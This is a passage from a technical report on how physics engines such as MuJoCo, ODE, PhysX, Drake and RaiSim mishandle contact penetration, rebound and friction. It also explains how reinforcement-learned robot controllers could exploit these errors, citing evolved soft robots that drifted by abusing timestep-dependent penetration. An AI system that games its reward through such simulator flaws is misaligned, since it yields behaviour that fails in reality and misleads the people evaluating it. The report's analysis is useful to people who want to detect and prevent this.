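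MuJoCo had far fewer artifacts. They occurred in 2 of 400 episodes on the LIBERO benchmark and 5 of 300 on RoboCasa, and none threw an object faster than 1.6 m/s. In one, while the robot was putting a mug into a microwave, MuJoCo reported a contact 243 mm deep with a force of 412 N, although its distance function gave 1.4 mm. LIBERO also had real overlaps from badly prepared scenes. In 650 of its 2,000 stored starting states, objects were inside the floor or table, up to 37.7 mm deep. MuJoCo pushed them out at up to 1.83 m/s, but they settled before the controller began to act, and the controller's success rate was about the same as in the other scenes.

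## Penetration and rebound at contact

The can in the previous section flew out of its basket because PhysX tried to correct an overlap that did not exist. Real overlaps are routine, because a falling foot is usually slightly inside the floor by the time a time-stepping engine detects the contact. The engine then has to push the foot out, which is called depenetration. Someone has to choose how fast the engine pushes, and any speed left over afterward gives the foot kinetic energy that no motor supplied.

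The same example can illustrate every method. A 1 kg body lies still at a depth *δ* of 5 mm inside a flat floor, and the timestep *h* is 2 ms. Lifting it out takes *mgδ* = 0.049 J of energy.

### Springs and dampers

The oldest method treats the overlap as a compressed spring with a damper beside it:

f = max(0, kδ − cu)

Here *k* is the stiffness, *c* the damping and *u* the bodies' separation speed. The spring pushes harder as penetration deepens, the damper resists both approach and separation, and the max prevents the contact force from pulling the bodies together.

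A spring compressed by *δ* stores ½*kδ*² of energy. With a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, that is 0.125 J at 5 mm. If the body compressed the spring by falling on it, that energy came from the fall. But if another error or a badly prepared scene placed the body at that depth, the simulator has added energy to the system. Without damping, the example body is pushed out and rises 8 mm above the floor.

The timestep matters too, because the engine holds the force constant for a whole step. If a 1 kg body lands at 1 m/s on an undamped spring of 30,000 N/m, a 2 ms step returns it within 2% of its landing speed. With a 10 ms step, the rebound depends on how deep the body is when the engine first detects contact. At 10 mm, the engine applies 300 N for 10 ms, which changes the velocity by 3 m/s, so the body leaves at 2 m/s with four times its landing energy. At 5 mm, it leaves at 0.5 m/s. A controller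 that could time its landings would get the first outcome and avoid the second, even though the spring is not stiff enough to make the simulation unstable. The size of the effect depends on *kh*²/*m*, so light limbs and long steps make it worse.

ODE's *Manual* describes contact springs as "extremely error-prone". MuJoCo's developers more specifically object that the spring's force depends only on position and velocity, and doesn't account for other forces on the body. When a motor suddenly presses a foot down with another 300 N, the spring doesn't respond until the foot has sunk further. The simulator therefore introduces a new error at every step while correcting earlier ones.

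### The robots that shook themselves across the floor

The drifting soft robots mentioned at the start of this report are a good example of this. Cheney and colleagues produced them while evolving the shapes of soft bodies built from small cells. To save computation, their simulator set the timestep automatically, using a shorter step for bodies with more cells because it estimated that they would be less stable.

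According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator used a longer timestep for creatures with fewer cells, so evolution could lengthen the timestep by reducing the number of cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, and the lowest ones could then sink into the ground between steps without the engine detecting the collision. When the engine did detect the overlap, it pushed the cells up with a corrective force, and the repeated pushes made the bodies vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

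The vibration occurs because a longer timestep allows a deeper overlap, which produces a stronger push. The account is less clear about how the upward pushes became sideways travel. Probably a lopsided body rocks as it bounces, and friction holds it more during one half of the rock than the other. Of the three repairs, the larger minimum size and the new timestep rule made deep overlaps rarer, while the extra damping removed energy from those that still occurred.

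Most learned controllers can't change the timestep, but they can control which part of the body lands and how fast a foot hits the floor. The foot's speed at impact affects how deeply it penetrates.

### Correcting the velocity

Engines with hard contact have no spring. ODE and Bullet remove an overlap with Baumgarte stabilization, which at a contact means demanding a separation speed proportional to the depth:

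u⁺ ≥ βδ/h

The error reduction parameter (ERP), *β*, is the fraction of the overlap that the engine is meant to remove in one step. ODE's default is 0.2, and its manual recommends values from 0.1 to 0.8.

For the example body, *β* = 0.2 gives a speed of 0.2 × 0.005 / 0.002 = 0.5 m/s and a kinetic energy of 0.125 J. With *β* = 0.8, the speed is 2 m/s and the kinetic energy is 2 J, about forty times the energy needed to lift the body out of penetration.

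The target speed set by the formula falls as the body rises. After one step at *β* = 0.2 the body is 4 mm deep, so the target is only 0.4 m/s, then 0.32 m/s, and so on. A body held by a joint slows roughly this way, because a joint can pull as well as push, and the solver removes most of the speed it added. A floor can only push, so it can't slow the rising body. On the second step the body is still moving at 0.48 m/s, having lost a little speed to gravity. Because this exceeds 0.4 m/s, the contact applies no force and the body coasts. It leaves the floor at about 0.4 m/s and rises 8 mm. With *β* = 0.8 it rises 20 cm.

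Whether the speed survives depends on whether gravity can stop the body before it gets out. For a body with nothing on top of it, the depth at which it escapes is roughly

δ > 2gh²/β²

which is 2 mm for *β* = 0.2 and about a tenth of a millimetre for *β* = 0.8. From shallower overlaps the body settles back down. A load on top, or a motor pressing down, also keeps it in place.

This correction doesn't produce surplus energy in an ordinary landing. A body that arrives at speed *v* can be at most *vh* deep when the engine first detects the contact. The correction speed is then at most *βv*, so the correction returns at most *β*² of the energy that the engine removed by stopping the fall. This causes an unwanted bounce. To gain energy, a controller needs an overlap that forms without a matching loss of energy. It might get one from a solver that stopped too early and let a heavy load sink, from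 a contact normal that suddenly changed direction at a corner, or from false contacts like those in the basket.

The formula also makes *β* hard to compare between engines, because the correction speed depends on the time step as well. In the open-source engine Rapier, the source file *integration parameters* sets a default *β* of 0.8, with no effective limit on the correction, but the default step is 1/60 of a second. By the simple formula, a 5 mm overlap would give 0.24 m/s, about half the speed that ODE's much smaller default *β* gives with a 2 ms step.

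ODE softens its contacts with a second parameter, constraint force mixing or CFM, which lets the constraint give way in proportion to the force on it. The two parameters together amount to a spring and damper:

ERP = hk/(hk + c), CFM = 1/(hk + c)

Catto (2011), who wrote the Box2D engine, recalls in *Soft Constraints* that he assumed these formulas in ODE's manual were hackery without a mathematical basis, but later found that he was wrong. Solving them for the stiffness gives *k* = ERP/(*h* × CFM). With ODE's single-precision defaults and a 2 ms step, the "hard" floor is therefore a spring with a stiffness of 10 million N/m, and a 1 kg body rests about a micrometre inside it. Although ODE's manual rejects springs, this one behaves much better than a spring whose force is calculated from the depth at the start of the step, because ODE solves for the force that will be right at the end.

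The stiffness depends on the time step *h*, so the depth at which a body rests does too. Each time the step changes during a simulation, the resting depth changes, so the body jitters and may well gain energy. ODE's manual warns against varying the step for this reason.

### Moving the body without speeding it up

Another approach is to correct the position and leave the velocity alone. Bullet offers a version called split impulse. The engine computes the real velocity *v*⁺ with a plain contact constraint that only stops the approach. It separately computes a correction velocity *w*, equal to *βδ*/*h* for the example body, and moves the body using both:

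q⁺ = q + h(v⁺ + w)

Then it discards *w*, so the next step begins with the real velocity only. The body climbs out over several steps and stops.

This still creates energy, because the body ends up 5 mm higher and nothing did the 0.049 J of work needed to lift it. But a controller can't easily use this as a source of power, because the body has to sink again before the engine will lift it again, and the engine removes the energy of each fall on landing. A controller can gain more if the correction pushes a limb against something springy, which stores the energy and releases it as motion.

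Position-based dynamics, a method common in games, also corrects positions directly, but then computes each body's velocity from how far it moved during the step. Unless the engine excludes the correction from this calculation, removing a 5 mm overlap in one 2 ms step leaves the body moving at 2.5 m/s.

The *Contact and Collision* documentation for ArtiSynth, a biomechanics toolkit, notes that soft contact corrects positions as part of its normal behaviour, which avoids the extra solve that a separate position correction needs.

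### Capping the speed

PhysX lets users limit how fast a body may come out of an overlap. Added to the velocity correction above, such a cap gives

u⁺ ≥ min(βδ/h, v_max)

Capping the correction speed at *v*_max limits the kinetic energy the correction can give a body to ½*m* *v*_max² at a time. With *β* = 0.8 and a cap of 1 m/s, the example body rises 5 cm instead of 20 cm. With a cap of 0.1 m/s, the body is too slow to coast out, so the contact has to push it all the way to the surface. This takes about 50 ms, and the body barely rises above the surface.

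A lower cap on depenetration velocity can leave a body inside the floor for longer. According to the *Physics.defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity* page for Unity, a game engine that uses PhysX, very large caps can make collisions unstable and very small ones can cause depenetration to fail. The page's sample code sets the cap to 5 m/s, which is high by robotics standards. A body leaving the floor straight up at that speed rises about 1.3 m. ODE has a similar cap for contacts, which is infinite by default, and its manual suggests lowering it to stop deeply embedded objects from popping out.

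A low cap on depenetration speed seems better for training, even though it doesn't prevent the overlap, because a limb that comes out slowly gives a controller less speed to exploit. Zhou and colleagues' basket test supports this, since a cap of 0.1 m/s was the only PhysX setting they tried that threw no cans. The exception would be a task where being inside something is useful, such as getting through a thin wall.

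### MuJoCo's target acceleration

MuJoCo begins with the acceleration it would like the contact to have, and then achieves only part of it. MuJoCo's developers call the target the reference acceleration:

a_ref = −bu − kr

Here *r* is the signed distance between the surfaces, negative in penetration, and *b* and *k* are a damping and a stiffness. If *a*₀ is the acceleration the contact point would have with no contact force, the acceleration it actually gets is approximately

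a = d·a_ref + (1 − d)·a₀

The impedance *d* is a number between 0 and 1. When it is near 1, the contact almost reaches its target acceleration, and when it is near 0, the contact has little effect. The contact still can't pull, so it applies no force when the target acceleration is below *a*₀. Because *a*₀ includes the effects of motors, gravity and everything else, this method avoids the main fault that MuJoCo's developers find in plain springs.

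Users don't normally set *b* and *k* directly. A setting called solref holds a time constant *T* and a damping ratio *ζ*, which default to 0.02 s and 1. Another, solimp, holds five numbers that shape the impedance, which by default rises from 0.9 at the surface to 0.95 at a depth of 1 mm. The conversion formulas in MuJoCo's modelling guide are

b = 2/(d_w T), k = d(r)/(d_w² T² ζ²)

where *d_w* is the impedance at full depth. When the impedance is constant, everything combines into an ordinary damped spring:

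a = −(2/T)u − r/(T²ζ²) + (1 − d)a₀

With *ζ* = 1 the spring is critically damped, so it returns as fast as it can without overshooting. The example body reaches a top speed of *δ*/(2.718*T*), or 0.09 m/s, and then gravity slows it as it nears the surface, because the contact can only push. The body leaves the floor only if it starts deeper than about 10*gT*², which is 4 cm at the default time constant. Shortening the time constant to 8 ms lowers this limit to 6 mm, which fits the basket test, where the same change made MuJoCo throw many more cans.

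The table gives each method's result for the example body. The spring result uses the exact solution, and the others use semi-implicit Euler.

| Method | Top upward speed | Rise above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Spring of 10,000 N/m, no damping | 0.40 m/s | 8 mm |
| Velocity correction, β = 0.2 | 0.50 m/s | 8 mm |
| Velocity correction, β = 0.8 | 2.0 m/s | 20 cm |
| The same, capped at 1 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 5 cm |
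| The same, capped at 0.1 m/s | 0.10 m/s | under 1 mm |
| Position-only correction | 0 | 0 |
| MuJoCo, T = 20 ms | 0.09 m/s | 0 |
| MuJoCo, T = 4 ms | 0.62 m/s | 15 mm |

The last row uses the shortest time constant that MuJoCo normally accepts, which is twice the timestep. At that setting, the body rebounds higher than it does with ODE's default. MuJoCo's gentler rebound comes mostly from its default time constant, so stiffening the contacts to reduce penetration makes the body rebound higher.

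Genesis World, a newer simulator, follows MuJoCo's convention, but its *Rigid constraint model* lists a default time constant of 0.01 s, half of MuJoCo's, so overlapping bodies separate twice as fast. According to the documentation, contacts are deliberately soft to keep the simulation stable at timesteps that would make a hard-contact solver explode.

### Unwanted bounce

MuJoCo has no setting for restitution. How much a body bounces depends on the damping ratio, and the relationship isn't obvious. For a fast impact and a short timestep, solving the spring equation until the contact stops pushing gives these values:

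| Damping ratio | Restitution | Share of drop height recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 0.51 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 55% |

A critically damped contact can still bounce. A critically damped spring pulls on the body at the end of its return, but a contact can only push, so the body leaves the surface with up to 14% of its landing speed. At MuJoCo's default time constant, gravity holds the body down after any impact slower than about 4 m/s, so a walking robot should rarely bounce this way.

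Lowering the damping ratio *ζ* also makes the contact stiffer, because the formula for stiffness *k* divides by *ζ*², while the formula for damping *b* doesn't contain *ζ*. Lowering the ratio from 1 to 0.1 therefore leaves the damping unchanged and makes the contact 100 times stiffer. To control bounce, MuJoCo's guide suggests another format, in which the user enters stiffness and damping directly as negative numbers. Zero damping then gives a perfectly elastic collision.

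Converting a model from one simulator to another can silently change how objects bounce. The simulator Newton can run its models on a GPU version of MuJoCo, translating contact stiffness and damping into MuJoCo's solref parameter. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, if either value is zero or negative, Newton substitutes MuJoCo's defaults. A user who sets damping to zero to make a surface bouncy therefore gets a critically damped one.

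Underdamped contact usually comes from a wrong parameter rather than a simulator error, because a hopping robot that learns to use a springy floor gets back only the energy it put in. An energy check therefore won't detect the problem, but the robot will still fail on concrete.

### Impacts that add energy through friction

Engines with hard contact often have a restitution setting, *e*, based on Newton's law of restitution, which sets the rebound speed to *e* times the approach speed. When *e* is below 1, a ball dropped straight down loses energy on impact, but the same law can add energy in an impact with friction.

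Impact calculations that combine Newton's law with Coulomb friction can add kinetic energy. In the best-known example, which Thomas Kane and David Levinson gave in the 1980s, a double pendulum gains kinetic energy when its tip strikes a rough surface.

For example, a uniform 1 kg rod slopes at 45 degrees with its lower end on the left. It moves without rotating, at 1 m/s downwards and 0.6 m/s to the right, so its kinetic energy is 0.68 J. The lower end hits a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a restitution of 0.9.

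The floor pushes up on the rod's lower left end, which turns the rod clockwise. This rotation swings the end to the left and would reverse its slide, but friction pushes to the right strongly enough to keep the end from sliding. For the end to leave upwards at 0.9 m/s without sliding, the floor must deliver impulses of 0.96 N·s upwards and 0.34 N·s to the right. The horizontal impulse is 0.35 times the vertical one, well within the friction limit.

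The work an impulse does equals the impulse times the average of the contact point's velocities before and after, in the direction of the impulse:

- upwards: 0.9625 × (−1 + 0.9)/2 = −0.048 J
- sideways: 0.3375 × (0.6 + 0)/2 = +0.101 J

The rod leaves with 0.73 J, 8% more than it had before the impact. The extra energy comes from friction, which should remove energy. In a real impact, friction opposes the sliding at each instant. The calculation uses only the start and finish of the impact, so it applies a rightward impulse to an end of the rod that was initially moving right. Newton's restitution law then imposes the full rebound speed regardless of the effect of friction.

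For this rod, the energy gain disappears when restitution falls to 0.8. With zero restitution, and friction that opposes the final sliding direction, an impact can never add energy, whatever the shape of the body. A controller for a walking robot with no restitution in its contacts therefore can't use this error. A controller that bats or juggles bouncy objects might, since it can choose the angle and sliding speed at each impact. William Stronge later proposed a definition of restitution that prevents this error by limiting the energy recovered during rebound to a fraction of the energy absorbed during compression.

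### How soft a floor should be

MuJoCo's developers point out that real materials deform, and argue that softness also makes some behaviour more realistic. For example, an object resting on a soft surface should rise a little when pushed sideways, and in MuJoCo it does. They also note that when a robot pushes on a rigid wall without moving, the force can't be inferred from the motion, but with a soft wall it can be inferred from the depth of the dent.

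These are good arguments for having some compliance, but not for any particular amount. For a constant impedance, the depth at rest is

δ = |a₀|(1 − d)T²ζ²

Penetration depth is load times compliance, and the user sets the compliance. With an impedance of 0.95 and the default time constant, a body lying on the floor under its own weight sinks 0.2 mm. The formula for this depth doesn't contain the mass, so a 100 kg body sinks as far as a 1 kg one, whereas on a real rubber mat the heavier body would sink much further.

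In the formula, penetration depth is proportional to the acceleration that the load would cause without the contact, so light parts under heavy loads sink furthest. Suppose a robot's leg presses down with 300 N through a foot with an effective mass of 1 kg. Without the floor, the foot would accelerate at 300 m/s², so it sinks 6 mm, about thirty times as far as it would under its own weight.

Scaling contact stiffness with mass makes the floor less realistic but harder to exploit. The error of a plain spring grows with *kh*²/*m*, where *k* is the stiffness, *h* the timestep and *m* the mass, so a light toe can gain energy from a floor that is safe for the torso. MuJoCo's scaling keeps this ratio about the same for every body.

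MuJoCo also assumes that every material recovers its shape before the next contact. Its developers give the example of a finger pushed into something soft, pulled back quickly and pushed in again. The surface should still be dented at the second push, but in the simulator it has already recovered. A foot that taps rapidly on a foam mat would therefore get more support in simulation than in reality.

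Fitting the parameters to real measurements reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. In *CLASH*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm strike 3D-printed blocks while cameras tracked the motion. They trained a small neural network on 100,000 MuJoCo collisions with varied friction and damping ratios, and used it to find the parameters that best matched the real impacts. They then adjusted the network on as few as ten real collisions. The adjusted network predicted real impacts better than MuJoCo, whose remaining error they attribute to effects it doesn't model. With the network handling collisions inside the simulator, controllers trained by reinforcement learning succeeded twice as often at a task that required pushing a real block several times.

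A learned collision model may not prevent exploitation. He and colleagues trained their model to minimize the squared error in the velocities after impact, which favors accuracy on the collisions in the data but doesn't rule out impacts that add energy. The training data covered approach speeds from 0.2 to 0.8 m/s, and training a controller to maximize reward doesn't keep it within that range.

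## Friction approximations and false traction

A walking robot moves forward because friction stops its feet from sliding back. Coulomb's law caps that friction at *μ* times the normal force, in every direction along the surface. Engines replace this cap with an approximation that is easier to compute. Depending on the approximation, the simulated friction on a foot may exceed Coulomb's cap, be too weak, or point in the wrong direction.

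### A round limit made square

Take two perpendicular axes along the floor and split the friction force into *f_x* and *f_y*. The exact limit is

√(f_x² + f_y²) ≤ μf_N

The permitted friction forces fill a disc when seen from above. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, a block stays put on any slope up to 38.7 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 0.8. On a level floor, a robot can accelerate at up to 7.8 m/s² in any direction.

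The simplest replacement gives each axis its own limit:

|f_x| ≤ μf_N and |f_y| ≤ μf_N

The approximation replaces the disc with a square drawn around it, whose corners are √2 times as far from the centre as the disc's edge. A foot pushing along the diagonal gets an effective friction coefficient of 1.13, enough to hold a block on a slope of 48.5 degrees. The advantage is that the contact problem becomes a linear complementarity problem (LCP), a standard type for which solvers have been developed for decades.

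A square can also fit inside the disc:

|f_x| + |f_y| ≤ μf_N

A square inscribed in the friction circle, with its corners on the axes, gives the right friction along the axes and too little between them, while a square drawn around the circle gives too much between them. In three dimensions, both squares turn the friction cone into a four-sided pyramid, so readers can't tell from the term "pyramidal friction" alone whether an engine gives too much grip or too little.

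| Limit, with μ = 0.8 | Along an axis | Along the diagonal | Steepest slope, facing down the diagonal | Top acceleration on the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact cone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 38.7° | 7.8 m/s² |
| Separate limit per axis | 0.80 | 1.13 | 48.5° | 11.1 m/s² |
| Four-sided pyramid inside the cone | 0.80 | 0.57 | 29.5° | 5.5 m/s² |

Adding sides to the pyramid reduces the error but increases the computation. An eight-sided pyramid inside the cone has a coefficient of 0.74 in its weakest direction.

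A square limit also changes the direction of friction on a sliding body. Under the maximum dissipation principle, friction takes the permitted value that removes the most energy, which in a square is almost always at a corner. Suppose a block slides at 1 m/s, 30 degrees away from the x axis, on a floor with separate limits per axis. Friction slows both components of its velocity at 7.8 m/s², so the smaller one reaches zero first and the block finishes sliding along the x axis. It stops after 5.0 cm, about 12 degrees off course. Under the exact law it would travel 6.4 cm in a straight line.

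The momentum check can detect the extra grip, because a robot that has it can exceed the *μg* limit on its average horizontal acceleration. An energy check misses it, because the friction still only removes energy from the sliding block.

### Limits based on an old normal force

The friction limit depends on the normal force, which the solver is still computing. Pushing a foot sideways can change how hard it presses on the floor, so the friction and normal forces depend on each other.

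The biomechanics toolkit ArtiSynth uses what its documentation calls box friction. It computes friction along two perpendicular directions and takes the normal force from the previous solve. The documentation says this gives a convex problem that takes less computation and is more robust to solve, with some loss of accuracy.

If the simulator sets the friction limit from the previous timestep's normal force, the limit is one step out of date. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, a foot that carried 300 N and has just been unloaded can still produce up to 240 N of friction for the next 2 ms. The resulting impulse of 0.48 N·s can change the speed of a 10 kg robot by about 5 cm/s. A landing foot gets no friction on its first step. Over many steps the two errors cancel, because every normal force sets exactly one friction limit, so the delay changes when friction is available but not the total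 friction impulse available to a controller.

Projected Gauss-Seidel has a milder version of this error. It updates a contact's normal force and then uses that estimate to cap the friction, so the cap is only as accurate as the estimate. In the earlier stack with the 1,000 kg block on top, the friction limit at the floor after ten sweeps would be about one percent of its correct value, like the normal impulse, and a small push would make the stack slide.

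Another method, staggered projections, solves for all the normal forces with friction held fixed, then for all the friction forces with the normal forces held fixed, and repeats until they agree. Le Lidec and colleagues say five rounds are typically enough, although the method isn't guaranteed to converge.

### Friction that creeps

A parked car on a hill stays still because static friction supplies whatever force is needed to hold it, up to a limit. This is hard for a solver because zero sliding speed is compatible with a whole range of forces. Many engines smooth the law by making friction proportional to sliding speed until it reaches the limit. Below the limit, friction then acts like viscous drag, so a body under any sideways load has to creep before friction can resist it.

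In MuJoCo, creep follows from the target acceleration described in the previous section. With elliptic cones, MuJoCo's name for the round limit, the target has no spring term in the friction directions, because the engine doesn't store the place where a foot first touched down and so has no position error to correct. For a body held by a single contact, the acceleration along the surface is roughly

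a = −d·b·u + (1 − d)·a₀

where *u* is the sliding speed, *d* the impedance, *b* the damping and *a*₀ the acceleration the body would have without contact. Setting *a* to zero and using the formula for *b* gives a steady creep of

u = (1 − d)·a₀·T/2

On a slope of 20 degrees, *a*₀ is 3.4 m/s². With an impedance of 0.95 and the default time constant of 0.02 s, the body creeps downhill at 1.7 mm/s, or 10 cm a minute, although the slope is well below the angle at which it should slip.

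This slip usually makes a controller's task harder, because a gripped object slowly slides out of the hand. It helps when the task is to move something that should stay stuck. A 50 kg crate on a floor with *μ* = 0.8 should stay still until the push reaches 392 N. By the same formula, a robot in the simulator that pushes with only 100 N moves it at 1 mm/s, or 2 cm in a 20-second episode, which could matter if the benchmark counts a few centimetres as success. The error would pass both the energy and the momentum check. Measuring how far a contact point moves while its friction force is still below the limit would reveal it.

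More solver iterations don't stop this creep, because it belongs to the problem that the solver is solving. A perfectly converged answer creeps too.

### Sliding bodies that rise off the floor

Convex relaxation loosens the complementarity rule so that the contact problem becomes convex and standard optimization methods can solve it. The simulators MuJoCo and Drake both do this.

The exact law requires *f_N u_N* = 0. The relaxed law requires only that the normal and friction terms cancel:

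f_N u_N + f_T · u_T = 0

For a contact that sticks, *u_T* is zero and nothing changes. For one that slides, friction has magnitude *μf_N* and opposes the motion, so the equation becomes

f_N (u_N − μ|u_T|) = 0

If the floor exerts any force on the body, the body must be separating from it at *μ* times its sliding speed. For a body sliding at 1 m/s with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the separation speed is 0.8 m/s, which opens a gap of 1.6 mm over a 2 ms step.

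The gap doesn't keep growing, because in the next step the engine counts the existing gap toward the required separation. Once the gap equals *hμ*|*u_T*|, the body can slide at constant height while the floor exerts normal and friction forces on it from 1.6 mm away. This gap halves if the timestep or the sliding speed halves. The mathematician Mihai Anitescu derived the distance when he proposed the relaxation in 2006.

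A body that suddenly starts sliding doesn't settle smoothly at that height. For example, under the exact law, a 1 kg point mass sliding along a hard floor at 1 m/s slows by less than 2% in one 2 ms step. Under the relaxed equations, the same step leaves it with a sliding speed of 0.60 m/s and an upward speed of 0.48 m/s, so it hops 12 mm into the air. Shortening the timestep *h* hardly changes the hop, because the required separation speed doesn't depend on *h*.

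A controller rewarded for height could in principle use this by landing with a skid, which would turn forward speed into upward speed. The total kinetic energy still falls, from 0.50 to 0.30 J, and the friction force stays within its cone, so neither the energy check nor the momentum check would flag the hop. To detect it, an engineer would have to look for contacts that push while the surfaces are separating.

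These figures are for hard contacts. MuJoCo applies the relaxation to accelerations, softens it, and by default produces contact force only when the bodies overlap, so the effect there differs in size.

MuJoCo's developers acknowledge the effect. They write that normal force and normal velocity can both be positive, that friction may not remove as much energy as it should, and that a body must move slightly in the normal direction to start slipping. They call these effects "numerically small yet undesirable". But they argue that the LCP and convex models are two different approximations to reality, and that calling the convex model a degraded copy of the exact laws assumes hard contact. They add that LCP models with friction lead to NP-hard problems, for which no known method is fast in the worst case, and that many popular engines therefore rely on poorly documented shortcuts.

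The reply justifies some upward movement but not the amount. How far a rubber sole rises depends on its stiffness and load, while the gap in the hard-contact equations depends on the sliding speed and the timestep, which isn't a material property. Le Lidec and colleagues, who otherwise criticize MuJoCo's approximations, say it is still debated whether the effect is prohibitive for robotics.

Friction may also affect normal force unexpectedly. A MuJoCo user on GitHub described a box on a pendulum that swung into a soft, undamped plane. The box sprang back as expected with a friction coefficient of 0.1, but with a coefficient of 1.0 the plane lost so much stiffness that the box swung through to the other side. Elliptic friction cones gave much the same result. This single report doesn't establish the cause.

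### Testing the models side by side

Comparing whole engines can't isolate the effect of the friction model, because engines also differ in collision detection and much else. Le Lidec and colleagues therefore rewrote the main contact methods in a single C++ library, ContactBench, where every method uses the same collision code and rigid-body dynamics. They used a 1 ms timestep by default and let each solver run for up to 10,000 iterations, far more than engines usually allow, so that most of the remaining error would come from the contact model.

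The drawback is that these solvers are reimplementations. RaiSim is closed source, so the team rebuilt its solver from the published description. Their version of Drake's solver uses a simpler search for the length of each step, which affects its speed more than its answers.

In the first friction test, a cube started sliding along the x axis of a plane. The linearized cone gave it a sideways velocity, and the convex relaxation made it bounce vertically.

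In a second test, they pulled a 1 kg cube across a plane with a friction coefficient of 0.4, using a force that rose from 0 to 20 N over one second. The reference was a solution of the exact laws with a 0.01 ms timestep. The relaxed model's error grew in proportion to the timestep, as the formula for the gap predicts. As the timestep grew, the energy stayed nearly the same in the exact model and RaiSim's model but changed visibly in the relaxed model. They acknowledge that the cube reached high speeds for robotics, which makes the effect easier to see.

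RaiSim's model prevents the lift by requiring a sliding contact to have zero normal velocity, but it doesn't satisfy maximum dissipation. When a normal push at the contact also moves the contact point sideways, as it often does at the end of a jointed leg, the friction doesn't point exactly opposite to the sliding. In the pulled-cube test, the contact points slid faster than under the exact laws.

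While the same cube stuck to the plane, its four contact points could push sideways without any visible effect, as long as the pushes cancelled. Solvers that work contact by contact, including RaiSim's, produced such forces and in effect stretched the cube. Under the exact laws, the stretching vanished once the cube slid, but with RaiSim's model it continued. Methods that treat all contacts together seemed to avoid it, although Le Lidec and colleagues present this as an observation they can't yet prove.

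In a test that pushed Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, sideways while it stood, compliance in the friction directions removed true static friction, so the feet oscillated along the floor and never came fully to rest. The compliance also removed the internal forces, which is an advantage of MuJoCo's approach.

In the final experiment, the robot Solo-12 walked under model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the start of each plan. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the feet mostly stuck and the contact model hardly affected the robot's speed. On ground with 10 cm bumps and a coefficient of 0.3, the speeds under the relaxed model and RaiSim's model differed significantly from the speed under the exact laws. The solver for the exact laws wasn't fully reliable on the bumpy ground, because it sometimes ran out of iterations.

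This controller wasn't trained in any of the simulators, so the walking test doesn't show exploitation. It does suggest that a controller has little friction error to exploit when it keeps its feet planted on a grippy floor, and much more when it can slide.

### What the engines do now

MuJoCo offers both a pyramid and a round (elliptic) cone. It builds the pyramid from four edge forces, each combining a normal push with friction along one axis, and scales them to stay within the round cone, so the pyramid gives too little grip between the axes but never too much. According to MuJoCo's *XML Reference*, elliptic cones are "a better model of the physical reality", but the pyramid is the default because it sometimes makes the solver faster and more robust.

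That default is easy to overlook. Borse, Xie and colleagues (2026) write in *ComFree-Sim* that MuJoCo enforces the full friction cone, but it does so only if the user selects that option. Le Lidec and colleagues tested the relaxed model with a round cone, so their results describe MuJoCo's elliptic option better than its default.

MuJoCo doesn't offer pyramids with more sides, because a solver for them would be slower than the one for the round cone. No number of sides would reproduce the round cone when contacts are soft. A soft contact penalizes motion beyond the limit gradually, and this penalty has a different shape around flat sides than around a round surface. The developers say this difference made fine grasping hard with the pyramid in earlier versions.

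Three other settings affect friction in MuJoCo:

- The default solver, Newton's method, stops after at most 100 iterations. Raising the limit helps only if the solver was reaching it.
- The setting impratio, 1 by default, makes friction stiffer than the normal contact without raising the coefficient. A value of 10 would slow the creep on the 20-degree slope to about 1 cm a minute. The documentation advises against high values with the pyramid, whose edges mix normal and friction forces.
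- The no-slip pass, off by default, solves the friction forces a second time with no softness. This suppresses creep, but the two solutions together no longer answer a single well-defined problem, and the developers warn that the pass can occasionally make models with complicated contacts unstable.

For the other main engines, the table follows the 2023 classification by Le Lidec and colleagues. Individual versions and settings may differ from it.

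| Engine | Friction model | Main error | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | Convex relaxation, pyramid by default | Weak diagonals, creep, lift while sliding | Elliptic cone, higher impratio, no-slip pass |
| Drake | Convex relaxation, round cone | Lift while sliding | Smaller timestep |
| RaiSim | Round cone, no lift | Friction not exactly opposed to sliding | No setting identified |
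| Bullet, ODE, PhysX, DART | LCP with separate limits per axis | Strong diagonals, internal forces | More sides, where available |
| ArtiSynth | Separate limits per axis, earlier normal force | Strong diagonals, grip at the wrong moment | Smaller timestep for the timing error |

Bullet, ODE, PhysX and DART use projected Gauss-Seidel by default. More iterations bring the result closer to the exact solution of the contact problem as formulated, but that formulation still has a square friction limit.

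Newer engines use approximations from the same set. Genesis World includes a solver based on Drake's method, and its source code sets the friction regularization, the amount of smoothing that causes creep, to 0.001 by default. ComFree-Sim, which can replace the contact solver in MuJoCo's GPU version, has no iterative solver. It predicts how each contact would move without contact forces, measures how far this motion violates a many-sided version of the relaxed law, and applies an opposing force proportional to the violation. Borse and colleagues show that the resulting forces respect the friction limit. But the method computes each contact's force separately, so a foot stays exactly still only if the chosen stiffness and damping happen to match its inertia. Otherwise the foot should creep or overshoot.

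### Heading along a diagonal

To exploit separate friction limits for each axis, a controller needs to push diagonally between the axes. How easily it can do this depends on how the engine orients them. If the axes are fixed to the floor and the reward is for speed in any direction, the controller gains up to 41% more acceleration by turning 45 degrees. If the axes turn with the foot, it can get the same gain by walking with its feet twisted.

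If the reward is for progress along one of the axes, the extra friction along the diagonal adds no forward push, but it still helps the runner. On a real floor, a runner that uses all its grip to accelerate has none left to resist a sideways shove. When the simulator limits friction separately along each axis, the runner has full grip in both directions, so it can turn while accelerating as hard as its grip allows.

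A friction pyramid inscribed in the friction cone gives a walker no extra grip, but it can let objects slide too far. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, a puck pushed at 1 m/s along the diagonal between the friction axes slides 9.0 cm, compared with 6.4 cm under the exact cone. A controller rewarded for distance would learn to push the puck in that direction.

An easy test is to rotate the whole task by 45 degrees while keeping the friction axes fixed. With a round friction limit, the reward shouldn't change. Randomizing the friction coefficient would be less useful, because the limit stays square at every coefficient.

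The evidence for this error comes from Le Lidec and colleagues' work with a passive cube. Their experiments show that a square friction limit bends the cube's path, but they don't show a learning algorithm exploiting the greater friction along the square's diagonal. Faulty friction is also only one possible explanation for the sliding walker that Krakovna and colleagues describe.

### Vibrating a foot

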